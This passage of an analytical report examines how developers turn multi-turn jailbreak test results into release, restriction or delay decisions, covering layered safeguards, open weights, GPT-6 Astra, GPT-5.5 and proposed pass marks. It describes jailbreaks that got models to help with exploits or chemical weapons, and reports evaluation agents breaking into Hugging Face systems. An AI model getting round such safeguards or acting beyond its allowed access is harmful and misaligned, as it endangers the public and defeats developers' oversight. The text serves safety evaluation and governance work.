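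Multiplying the two published miss rates is therefore not good evidence of a product's safety. The developer should collect attacks that get past one layer and measure how many the other catches. It should also have an adaptive attacker test the complete product, since such an attacker will look for weaknesses the layers share.

Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence that different kinds of safeguard make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced successful attacks more than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well. But the probe and the classifiers were trained on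 closely related data, so they could all miss a kind of attack that the data didn't include.

Self-assessment could fail for the same reason as the model's own refusals. If a long conversation has led Claude to treat a request as legitimate, Claude may also rate the conversation as harmless. A monitor built from another model is less likely to make the same mistake, but it takes more compute because it has to process the conversation from the beginning.

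Extra layers also cause more false alarms when any one of them can block a request. Two layers that each wrongly block 0.05% of requests may together wrongly block up to 0.1%. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. A developer might reasonably let either layer block a reply about biological weapons but require both to agree before suspending an account.

### What is left when people can download the weights

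Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately can leave out the filters, exchange classifiers, reply rewriting and reasoning monitors. The developer also loses account signals, because it never sees the conversations. A developer could publish an activation probe with the model, but users wouldn't have to run it.

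The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes measures that limit a model's capabilities or shape its behaviour from those that detect misuse or control access. Only measures that limit capabilities or shape behaviour stay with the model when its weights are released. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own filters, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3, but an attacker can choose a host that has none.

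A test of an open-weight model with its filters on therefore applies only to the hosted service. When deciding whether to publish the weights, the developer has to assume that none of the outside safeguards will be present. It also can't add them later, whereas a developer that keeps the weights can install a new classifier the day after someone reports a jailbreak.

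## How have developers used multi-turn results in release decisions?

Developers have mostly used multi-turn results as supporting evidence that a model's safeguards are good enough. In the best-documented releases of 2026, developers delayed or restricted a model because of what it could do or because a government asked them to. No published rule tied these decisions to a multi-turn score. OpenAI gave the fullest account in its release of GPT-6 Astra, describing the delay, the tests and the added safeguards.

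### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion the night before the warning, after a few days of internal tests. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

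OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring to every agentic use of the model, and expanded its tests of the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official saying the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

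OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after a separate incident. During an earlier cyber evaluation, its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI used the pause to make its infrastructure more secure.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said that Astra's safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. By then it had added the refusal training, account monitoring and reasoning monitor described earlier. It reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. OpenAI made Astra generally available on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

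None of these announcements cites a jailbreak result as the cause of the delay. OpenAI attributed the delay to Astra's capabilities and the security of its own systems. It published the multi-turn results on release day as part of its evidence that the safeguards worked.

### What the multi-turn test could show

In this test, Astra had to resist all *n* attempts by adaptive held-out attackers, so one failure in 50 attempts counted the same as 50. The attackers came from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises, and the company scored each response by whether it could meaningfully help with a harmful request.

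OpenAI plots the results against *n* in a chart, but the text describes them only as an improvement over earlier models, without giving the number of turns, the maximum *n* or any score. OpenAI calls the improvement promising evidence that the training carries over to new attackers, because these attackers were quite different from those used in training. That is a reasonable inference about the direction of change, but the description could apply to a model that withstands nearly every attack or to one that still fails, only later than its predecessors.

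OpenAI ran the test with its production safeguards off, so the result applies only to the model, while the release decision was about the whole product. No result from this test could have proved the product safe or unsafe.

### Did Astra have to reach a score?

OpenAI sets no pass mark for the multi-turn test in the card's sections on jailbreaks and safeguards, although it does set numerical thresholds for capability. One virology test has a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. After OpenAI allowed for refusals, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, so the company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also required Astra to go through "blocking" alignment evaluations, which check for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. It describes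 no equivalent requirement for resistance to multi-turn attacks.

The static jailbreak tests offer a clue to how strict any unpublished pass mark could have been. On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and gave their scores alongside Astra's. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused, again without production safeguards:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
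|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The choice of attacks put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, so the differences within the GPT-6 family are more useful. OpenAI treats all three GPT-6 models as High capability in biology, so a pass mark based on that rating would apply to all of them. If OpenAI had such a pass mark for severe biological requests, it can't have been above 73%, because the company released Luna with that score. OpenAI may have accepted a lower score because an attacker would still have to get past the classifiers.

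It also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. A pass mark based only on resistance to attacks could therefore reward a model for being less useful.

The public card summarizes an internal safeguards report, which contains details that could help attackers. That report informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's final decision, and it may contain unpublished criteria. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examined earlier system cards from four developers, argues that readers should be able to trace the steps from a measurement to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For Astra, readers can trace the first step, from the multi-turn test to the claim that the model is more robust, but the public record doesn't show how much that claim counted in the release decision.

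### The tests with the safeguards on

OpenAI's other jailbreak tests are more relevant to the release because they covered the model together with its safeguards. The company replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them, and searched automatically for new ones. In the cyber tests, it checked whether a jailbroken Astra could still build working exploits on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra can score 100% on ExploitBench when a user has special access, so the test measures how much of that ability a jailbreak would unlock.

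The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits, but the search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations and continued to test them. The card doesn't give the number or severity of these jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell how serious the weaknesses were or how completely the mitigations fixed them.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra. OpenAI gave them more information than an ordinary user would have, including which part of the safeguards blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required a technique to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. This is good evidence, since the testers had an advantage over real attackers. It would be stronger if OpenAI had published how many hours they spent, because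 a failed search means much less after a day than after a month.

OpenAI reports that one measured part of its automated search on Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours, in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. It reported more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but readers can't tell from these figures which search was more thorough. The Astra figure leaves out the computation used by the attacker models and covers only part of the effort, and OpenAI's newer attackers need less computation to find a weakness. The internal searches also had access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' written policies, which outsiders can't see.

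SecureBio measured how often models refused both harmful and harmless biology requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI evidently accepted some additional refusals of harmless requests in return for stronger protection.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI could not check

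Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had direct evidence that its safeguards could fail. AISI's experts had taken six hours to develop the universal cyber jailbreak mentioned earlier. Unlike Astra's multi-turn test, the jailbreak targeted the safeguards around the model as well as its trained refusals.

OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that it then made several updates to the safeguards, but does not describe them. It gave AISI a version to retest, but a configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

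OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns in which expert red-teamers looked for ways around the cyber safeguards, including in longer agentic tasks. It reports that the launch version blocked every high-severity jailbreak these campaigns had found and verified, but it doesn't say whether it reran AISI's attack on that version. The updates may well have worked, but on the published evidence, nobody outside the company had confirmed this by launch.

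The Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal version of the safeguards report when it found that the risks were sufficiently minimised. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak but went ahead with the release, and it did not require independent confirmation of the fix before launch. Astra's longer delay began with a higher capability rating, not a worse jailbreak.

### What other developers report

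Anthropic reports multi-turn testing in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 (since followed by Fable 5.2). Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, with some differences, but gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 despite this small decline on a standard safety test.

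According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers around it. Mythos 5.1's single-turn decline may help explain why Franco found that a single persuasive message worked more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Anthropic's test used a different attacker from Franco's, so it is some independent evidence that the underlying model had become less resistant.

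Anthropic's main jailbreak result for Fable 5.1 is that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. This result is closer to a release criterion than OpenAI's multi-turn chart, because finding a critical-severity jailbreak would have an obvious consequence for release.

Google DeepMind and xAI organise their assessments around types of risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company identifies dangerous levels of capability, checks whether a model has reached them, and prepares mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. That decision can take a multi-turn result into account, but it is a judgement about all the evidence together, like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimised".

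Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, whose latest entry is dated 5 November 2026, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon but for no other Gemini 4 model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) divides safety into malicious use and loss of control, and separately assesses the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The model can run as a single agent or as several agents together, so the choice of configuration matters in any multi-turn test.

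These developers' published multi-turn results don't show which company's product is hardest to jailbreak, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards, AISI attacked GPT-5.5 with its production safeguards on, and Anthropic compares one Claude model with another. Each result can still help its developer track progress.

### Restricting access instead of delaying

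Developers don't have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. In 2026 they often gave a model, or its most dangerous abilities, to a small group first:

| Model | Who had access at first | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A limited set of partners working on cyber defence | A large increase in capabilities |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of trusted partners | A request from the US government |
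| Claude Fable 5 | The general public, with strict classifiers | Safeguards judged robust enough |
| GPT-6 Astra | The general public, with advanced cyber work limited to testers | The Critical cyber rating |

Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview when releasing later models. By June it judged its safeguards ready, and it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with added protection. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal and expected to reduce false alarms after launch. OpenAI also planned to keep testing GPT-5.6 during its limited preview before a wider release.

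A limited release reduces the number of possible attackers and lets the developer check who they are. It also gives the developer time to see how the safeguards perform in real use. But vetted partners have little reason to attack the model the way a criminal would, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards will withstand attacks after a public release.

Astra completed far more cyber tasks with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. With that access, it completed 92% of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 2.4% for standard Astra, and 76.9% of cyber red-teaming tasks, compared with 7.4%. The extra access was still limited, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

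A multi-turn test of standard Astra therefore doesn't cover Astra with Daybreak Blue. An attacker who takes over a trusted account may get exploit code without a jailbreak. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security.

These restrictions also affect legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some organisations from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users. It concludes that the models companies can buy off the shelf are deliberately less advanced than those the developers have.

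### What happens after release

A developer that hosts its own model can keep testing and repairing it after public release. OpenAI's process for GPT-5.6 was to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. A screenshot of one harmful reply doesn't show whether an attack works reliably, so OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit the whole attack, which it can then try to reproduce. It also has a team available around the clock for new findings.

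After fixing a jailbreak, the developer reruns it on later versions as a regression test, because new training or a change to the filters can undo the fix. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists regression testing among the checks the company ran on Astra before release.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence that a system will resist a new attack, since a filter may have learned only the exact wording of an old jailbreak. OpenAI's systematic variations help detect such narrow fixes, and new rounds of automated attacks can find weaknesses the collection doesn't cover.

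Through bounties, developers pay people outside the company for working jailbreaks, which gives finders a reason to report them privately instead of publishing or selling them. Anthropic's bounty programme for its classifiers set target questions and a standard of detail, so participants knew in advance what would count as a working jailbreak. Public claims often lack such a standard. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Until the two sides agree on what happened, the developer has no clear weakness to fix.

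A developer can also withdraw a hosted model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, in the same week that Fable 5 launched. The notice doesn't link the suspension to a jailbreak, but it shows that a company can cut off access quickly if it has to.

### Can the repair wait until after launch?

Developers have a reasonable case for releasing a model that may still have weaknesses. OpenAI thinks any model built with deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Because OpenAI hosts the model, it can also fix a weakness for every user at once.

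OpenAI also argues that someone building a biological weapon would probably need help many times, so the company could block the technique or ban the account before the attacker finished.

Delaying a release can also increase risk. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Releasing it gave defenders a chance to repair their systems before models became better at attacking, a chance that OpenAI warned might not last. When Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause, it made the related argument that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards continued.

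The main objection to repairing a model after launch is that people have already been exposed to the risk. Even if a new classifier stops further harmful answers, people can still use instructions they have already saved. The developer may also not know that a repair is needed, because an attacker who finds a useful jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

A simple example shows how far speed can help. Suppose 40 skilled people search for the same weakness after launch, each independently and at a steady rate that averages 60 days to find it. Thirty-six would report it at once, and the other four would use it. There is a 10% chance that one of those four finds it first. If someone honest finds it first and the repair takes three days, one of the four could still find it before the repair is finished. The total chance that an attacker gets to use the weakness is

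$$0.1 + 0.9\left(1 - e^{-4 \times 3/60}\right) \approx 0.26$$

Cutting the repair time to one day lowers this to about 16%, but even an instant repair leaves the 10% chance that an attacker finds the weakness first. To reduce that part of the risk, the developer has to make the weakness harder for attackers to find, limit who can look for it, or detect its use without waiting for a report.

A three-day repair may also be too slow for a model like Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working exploit for a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version. It built an exploit for a hardened operating system within 12 hours. An attacker who kept the jailbreak working and avoided the monitors throughout could finish before the repair. The argument that attackers need prolonged help is therefore stronger for biological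 weapons, which also require laboratory work, than for cyberattacks that a model can carry out alone.

Fixing weaknesses after launch is easiest to defend when thorough testing has found nothing serious and the developer can detect misuse quickly. It is much harder to defend when the developer already knows of a universal jailbreak, because the developer could fix it and retest before giving the public access. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a large developer can accept a delay of several weeks. For GPT-5.5, AISI needed a correctly configured version to rerun an attack it had already developed, and the rerun would probably have taken days.

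## What rule should turn a test result into a decision to release, restrict or delay?

A release rule needs a measure, a pass mark and a consequence for missing it. Most published proposals include only one or two of these, and none is enough by itself to turn a multi-turn success rate into a decision. The most defensible approach is to set a minimum that every model must meet, and to base decisions about models that meet it on a wider argument about risk, which the developer keeps testing after release.

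### What the proposals require

Conley and Chang end their study for Cisco with three rules for organisations that deploy AI models:

1. With every model release, publish the multi-turn ASR for each of five families of conversational strategy, as well as the overall figure.
2. Hold a release for review if its single-turn ASR has risen by more than 3 points in any of six categories. These are the three attack procedures and the three types of content with the highest success rates across the 15 models.
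3. Review by hand any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

Cisco designed the three rules to work with the testing tools that organisations already have. The first requires disclosure, and a model that breaks either of the other two goes to a reviewer. The decision is then up to the reviewer, so a model that breaks both of those rules could still be released.

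FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which accompanied its July leaderboard, sets a firmer condition. No known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds it covers should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a shared minimum built from defences that other developers already use. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails lacks protection that its developer could have copied from public descriptions, but a model that passes may still be insecure. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks, so a model can pass without being tested against adaptive multi-turn ones.

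GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for one domain. Developers would:

1. report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless prompts
2. report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do
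3. judge the safeguards separately for each major version on offer, since the same model may have different protections for different customers
4. specify how the requirements tighten as a model gives more biological help within one capability level
5. report how they reassess the safeguards when new findings appear
6. introduce trusted access for vetted researchers
7. add other oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers.

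These recommendations cover much of what a decision-maker needs to know but don't include a pass mark. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results and indicate which kinds of attacker a model's safeguards can stop.

The fourth approach is the safety case, in which a multi-turn result is one piece of evidence among many.

### Does the 15-point rule flag the right models?

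The 15-point rule looks reasonable at first in Cisco's own data. It flagged eight of the 15 models, and seven of those had multi-turn attack success rates above 20%. None of the models that passed had a rate above 16.20%.

The eighth was Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.89%. The rule flagged it because single-turn attacks succeeded much more often, 34.05% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed, although its multi-turn rate was about twice as high, at 16.20%. Nova 2 Lite's single-turn rate probably did justify a review, regardless of the gap between the two rates, because a real attacker can send a single message.

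A rule based on the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates can also miss the worst models. If single-turn attacks succeeded 80% of the time and multi-turn attacks 85%, the gap would be only 5 points and the model would pass. The rule can penalise improvement too. If both rates start at 30% and the developer trains the single-turn rate down to 10% while the multi-turn rate stays the same, the model is safer, but the gap grows from zero to 20 points and triggers a review.

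Conley and Chang want to catch models whose single-turn scores hide a weakness in longer conversations, and a large gap between the single-turn and multi-turn rates does show that the single-turn score is a poor guide. But testers must measure the multi-turn rate to calculate the gap, and they can judge that rate directly. A better rule would apply one limit to the higher of the two rates. That would catch the model with rates of 80% and 85%, and it would catch Nova 2 Lite for its high rate rather than for its gap.

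### Can a tester detect a 3-point change?

Conley and Chang chose 3 points because it is larger than the widest margin of error on any model's overall single-turn rate, which was 2.11 points. But the rule compares two releases, and each has its own margin. When the margins are equal and independent, the margin on the difference is √2 times as large:

$$2.11 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.98$$

Three points is therefore just enough for comparing two overall rates, each based on 2,006 prompts, but not for comparing rates in a single category, which has fewer prompts. If a category has 200 prompts and attacks succeed on 27% of them, close to the average rate for hate speech in Cisco's test, the margin on the difference between two releases is almost 9 points. Even if the model hasn't changed, there is a 25% chance that its measured rate will rise by more than 3 points. With six such categories, the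 chance of at least one false alarm is about 82%, assuming fresh prompts for each release and no overlap between categories. Reusing prompts would lower that chance, as would the overlap between Cisco's procedures and content types, but a developer could still spend much of its time reviewing models that had not become worse.

For a very resistant model, the rule is instead too lenient. The attack success rate could more than double, from 2% to 4.9%, without triggering a review.

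The choice of categories is a more serious weakness. The rule covers three content types, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, because those had the highest success rates. It would hold a release for review if the model swore slightly more often, but could pass one that had become much more likely to help with biological weapons. Choosing the categories by their potential harm would make more sense for a release decision.

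An obvious improvement would be to apply the 3-point limit to multi-turn attacks, but Cisco's multi-turn sample is too small for this. Each model faced about 466 attacks. If attacks succeed half the time, which is where the margin is widest, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{466}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points if the attacks are independent. At the other extreme, each of the roughly 97 conversations per model counts as only one observation:

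| | All attacks independent | Attacks in a conversation fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Independent observations per model | 466 | 97 |
| Margin on one model's rate | 4.5 points | about 10 points |
| Margin on the difference between two releases | 6.4 points | about 14 points |

The true figure probably lies between the two columns, and in either case a 3-point change could easily be chance. The first rule has the same problem, because splitting 466 attacks among five strategy families leaves about 93 for each, with a margin of error of up to 10 points even if all the attacks are independent. Published breakdowns can reveal a large weakness to one kind of attack, but they need to include margins of error.

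A developer could solve this with a larger test. It would need about 4,400 independent conversations for each release to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change from a rate near 50%. At ten turns per conversation and 2.5 cents per query, as in Young's replication, the test would cost about $1,100, though testing a frontier model would cost more.

### The case for a hard gate

A hard gate is a condition that good results elsewhere can't offset. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes one for high-risk systems, with scores for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. A system gets permission only if

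$$s_i \geq \tau_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $s_i$ is its score on one dimension and $\tau_i$ the minimum for that dimension. The alternative is to average the scores, which the proposal allows for low-risk administrative uses. A system that scored 95 on four dimensions and 20 on the fifth would average 80, and the average would hide the one result that should have stopped it.

The same problem arises when a developer averages across kinds of harm. FAR.AI's tests with expert-chosen attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A developer could truthfully report progress on biology, but a separate gate for each domain would still hold the model back.

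A hard gate is also easy to check and hard to reinterpret. If the developer publishes the pass mark before the test, everyone can see whether the model met it. This is most valuable when the developer can't reverse its decision, such as publishing a model's weights.

However, measurement errors can make this standard less strict than it appears. FAR.AI's automated judge missed about 24% of real successes. If its average error rates applied, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the measured 75% success rate that FAR.AI requires to call it universal. Error rates vary between attacks, and Timm and colleagues accept that their testing may have missed some jailbreaks. Failing this standard is therefore much stronger evidence than passing it.

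Small samples cause a similar problem when a model's true rate is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer requires an attack success rate below 10% and runs 97 independent conversations. The test would reject a model with a true rate of 8% about 23% of the time, and pass one with a true rate of 12% about 27% of the time. With 1,000 conversations, those error rates fall to about 1% and 3%.

The developer can build a safety margin into the threshold for release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that covers flaws in the assessment, later improvements in the model's capabilities and people bypassing its safeguards. Developers' own thresholds often lack one. A simple way to add a margin is to compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the measured attack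 success rate. A smaller test gives a wider interval and is harder to pass, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

### The case for weighing all the evidence

An attack success rate of 30%, measured without filters, may be tolerable for a hosted product but not for downloadable weights. A release rule based only on the model's score would give the same decision for both, whereas a safety case can account for the difference.

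Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The attacker they have in mind is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The argument has four main steps:

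1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the protected assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long they need for each number of answers.
3. A separate team tests how easily a banned user can return, and the developer adds the time lost to bans.
4. The developer estimates how many people would persist for that long, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much harm would follow.

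The time from the second and third steps enters the estimate through

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* the number a person can use per day, and *E(r)* the time needed to get that many past the safeguards. The two functions give the chance of success after a given time, with safeguards ("post") and without them ("pre"). The safeguards don't make the project impossible in this model. They make each stage of it arrive later.

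Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a person can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the person needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of those who start would continue for 20 days, but only one in twenty would continue for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get that far by 90%. A universal jailbreak would undo most of this, because someone who found one in two days could use it to get all 100 answers and finish in 22 days.

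Multi-turn tests can help estimate *E(r)* as long as the automated attacker is at least as good as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are more competent on average than the novices and have at least the same resources. An attacker model that loses track of its goal would not meet that condition.

Some of the method's most important inputs are guesses. For example, nobody has good data on how many people would spend 80 days trying to build a weapon. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that it suits harms that need many requests over days or weeks better than those that need only a few. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects more broadly that a safety case can't rule out risks nobody has identified, so a well-organised argument may create false confidence. The argument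 also becomes outdated as the model, its tools and its users change, which is why *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for developers to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life.

A developer can also write a safety case without relying on it to decide whether to deploy a model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument that Google DeepMind's models were not capable enough to scheme against their developer. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the argument, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

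### The case for monitoring and repair

No test before release can match the number and variety of people who will attack a model afterwards. One view is that a developer that hosts its model should therefore put less effort into perfecting its test score before release and more into finding and fixing weaknesses quickly.

Clymer and colleagues build this into their safety case. Their hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release, looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and commits to bringing the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the threshold. To test whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Because novices need time to complete a project, the simulated risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves two months to spare.

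The month is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues point out, and the three months depend on the example values they chose. The comparison between the two is more useful than either number. A developer can rely on repair only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the last term is the time between the safeguards failing and the risk becoming unacceptable. A slow biological project might satisfy this, but a fast cyberattack or a release of downloadable weights probably would not.

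The time a developer takes to notice a jailbreak may be the hardest to reduce. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of attacks given a few examples. But in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A developer that wants to rely on fixing jailbreaks should first have to show that it can, for instance by reporting a test jailbreak through its own public channel and timing the response.

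### Will developers train against a fixed test?

Developers will probably tune their models to the test, at least in part. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact versions in circulation. Cisco's second rule is especially vulnerable to such tuning because it names the six categories in advance. Conley and Chang themselves note that a fix aimed at a single attack procedure could noticeably improve the overall single-turn score. That fix would be worth making, but the improved score would exaggerate how much safer the model had become.

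The best approach is to keep the rule fixed and change the test requests. A developer or standards body can publish the domains, the number of attempts allowed and the pass mark while keeping the requests and the attacker models private. Gray Swan already keeps its test items private, and FAR.AI could draw a new random sample of technique combinations for every test. A developer could still train against the 67 underlying techniques, but a model that resisted new combinations of all of them would be harder to attack in practice.

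The developer also needs a rule for training on its own red team's queries. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer trains on them only through the routine patching that would also follow a real attack. Otherwise the safeguards might learn to stop only those red-teamers.

Testers can check whether a model's defenses also work against new attacks by running them alongside the old ones. If the old set succeeds 1% of the time and a new set of similar difficulty succeeds 12% of the time, the developer has mostly learned to block the old set, and the release decision should depend on the new set's success rate.

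### Can a judgement resist commercial pressure?

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to judge its risk acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' policies, found that several measure risk relative to their competitors. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without appearing worse. The study also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Gleave and Barton-Cooper add that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves and have a reputational reason to grade them low.

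A fixed mark reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the test. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and the developer requires fewer than 5% of requests to succeed. With five attempts per request, 4.9% succeed and the model passes, but with six, 5.9% succeed and it fails. A developer that can choose the number of attempts after seeing the results can therefore pass without changing the mark.

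The developer should therefore record the attackers, the budget, the judge and the threshold before testing starts. Afterwards, the developer should be able to use judgement to make the outcome stricter but not more lenient, as in Anthropic's draft severity scale. If a test is faulty, the developer can correct it and run it again, with a written explanation of the change.

For the judgements that remain, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests questions for the decision-maker. One is which claims in the safety case they could remove without changing the decision. If the multi-turn result is among them, the company shouldn't present it as a reason for the release. Another is what they might have misjudged if the decision proves unsafe six months later. The decision-maker also has to estimate the cost of declining or delaying,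 so that others can see the commercial pressure and weigh it against the risk.

A company can still rewrite its policy before its next model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that in aviation, the US regulator, rather than the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. A limit set outside the company is harder to loosen when a release is running late.

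### An invented decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a hosted model that can give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Before testing, it writes down three rules for the product with its safeguards on:

- A cheap search using static attacks must find no universal jailbreak.
- Held-out attackers get 20 conversations, of up to ten turns each, for each of 300 dangerous requests. If the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of requests that succeed at least once is below 5%, the public can have the product. Otherwise, only vetted customers can.
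- If anyone finds a universal jailbreak that gives dangerous help, the release waits until the developer has repaired the weakness and the finders have tested the repair.

The developer chose 20 conversations because its account controls suspended nearly every test attacker by that point.

The static search finds nothing. Without the filters, the adaptive attackers succeed on 123 of the 300 requests, or 41%. With all the safeguards on, they succeed on six, or 2%, with an upper confidence limit of about 4%. The product passes narrowly, since nine successes would have put the limit above 5%.

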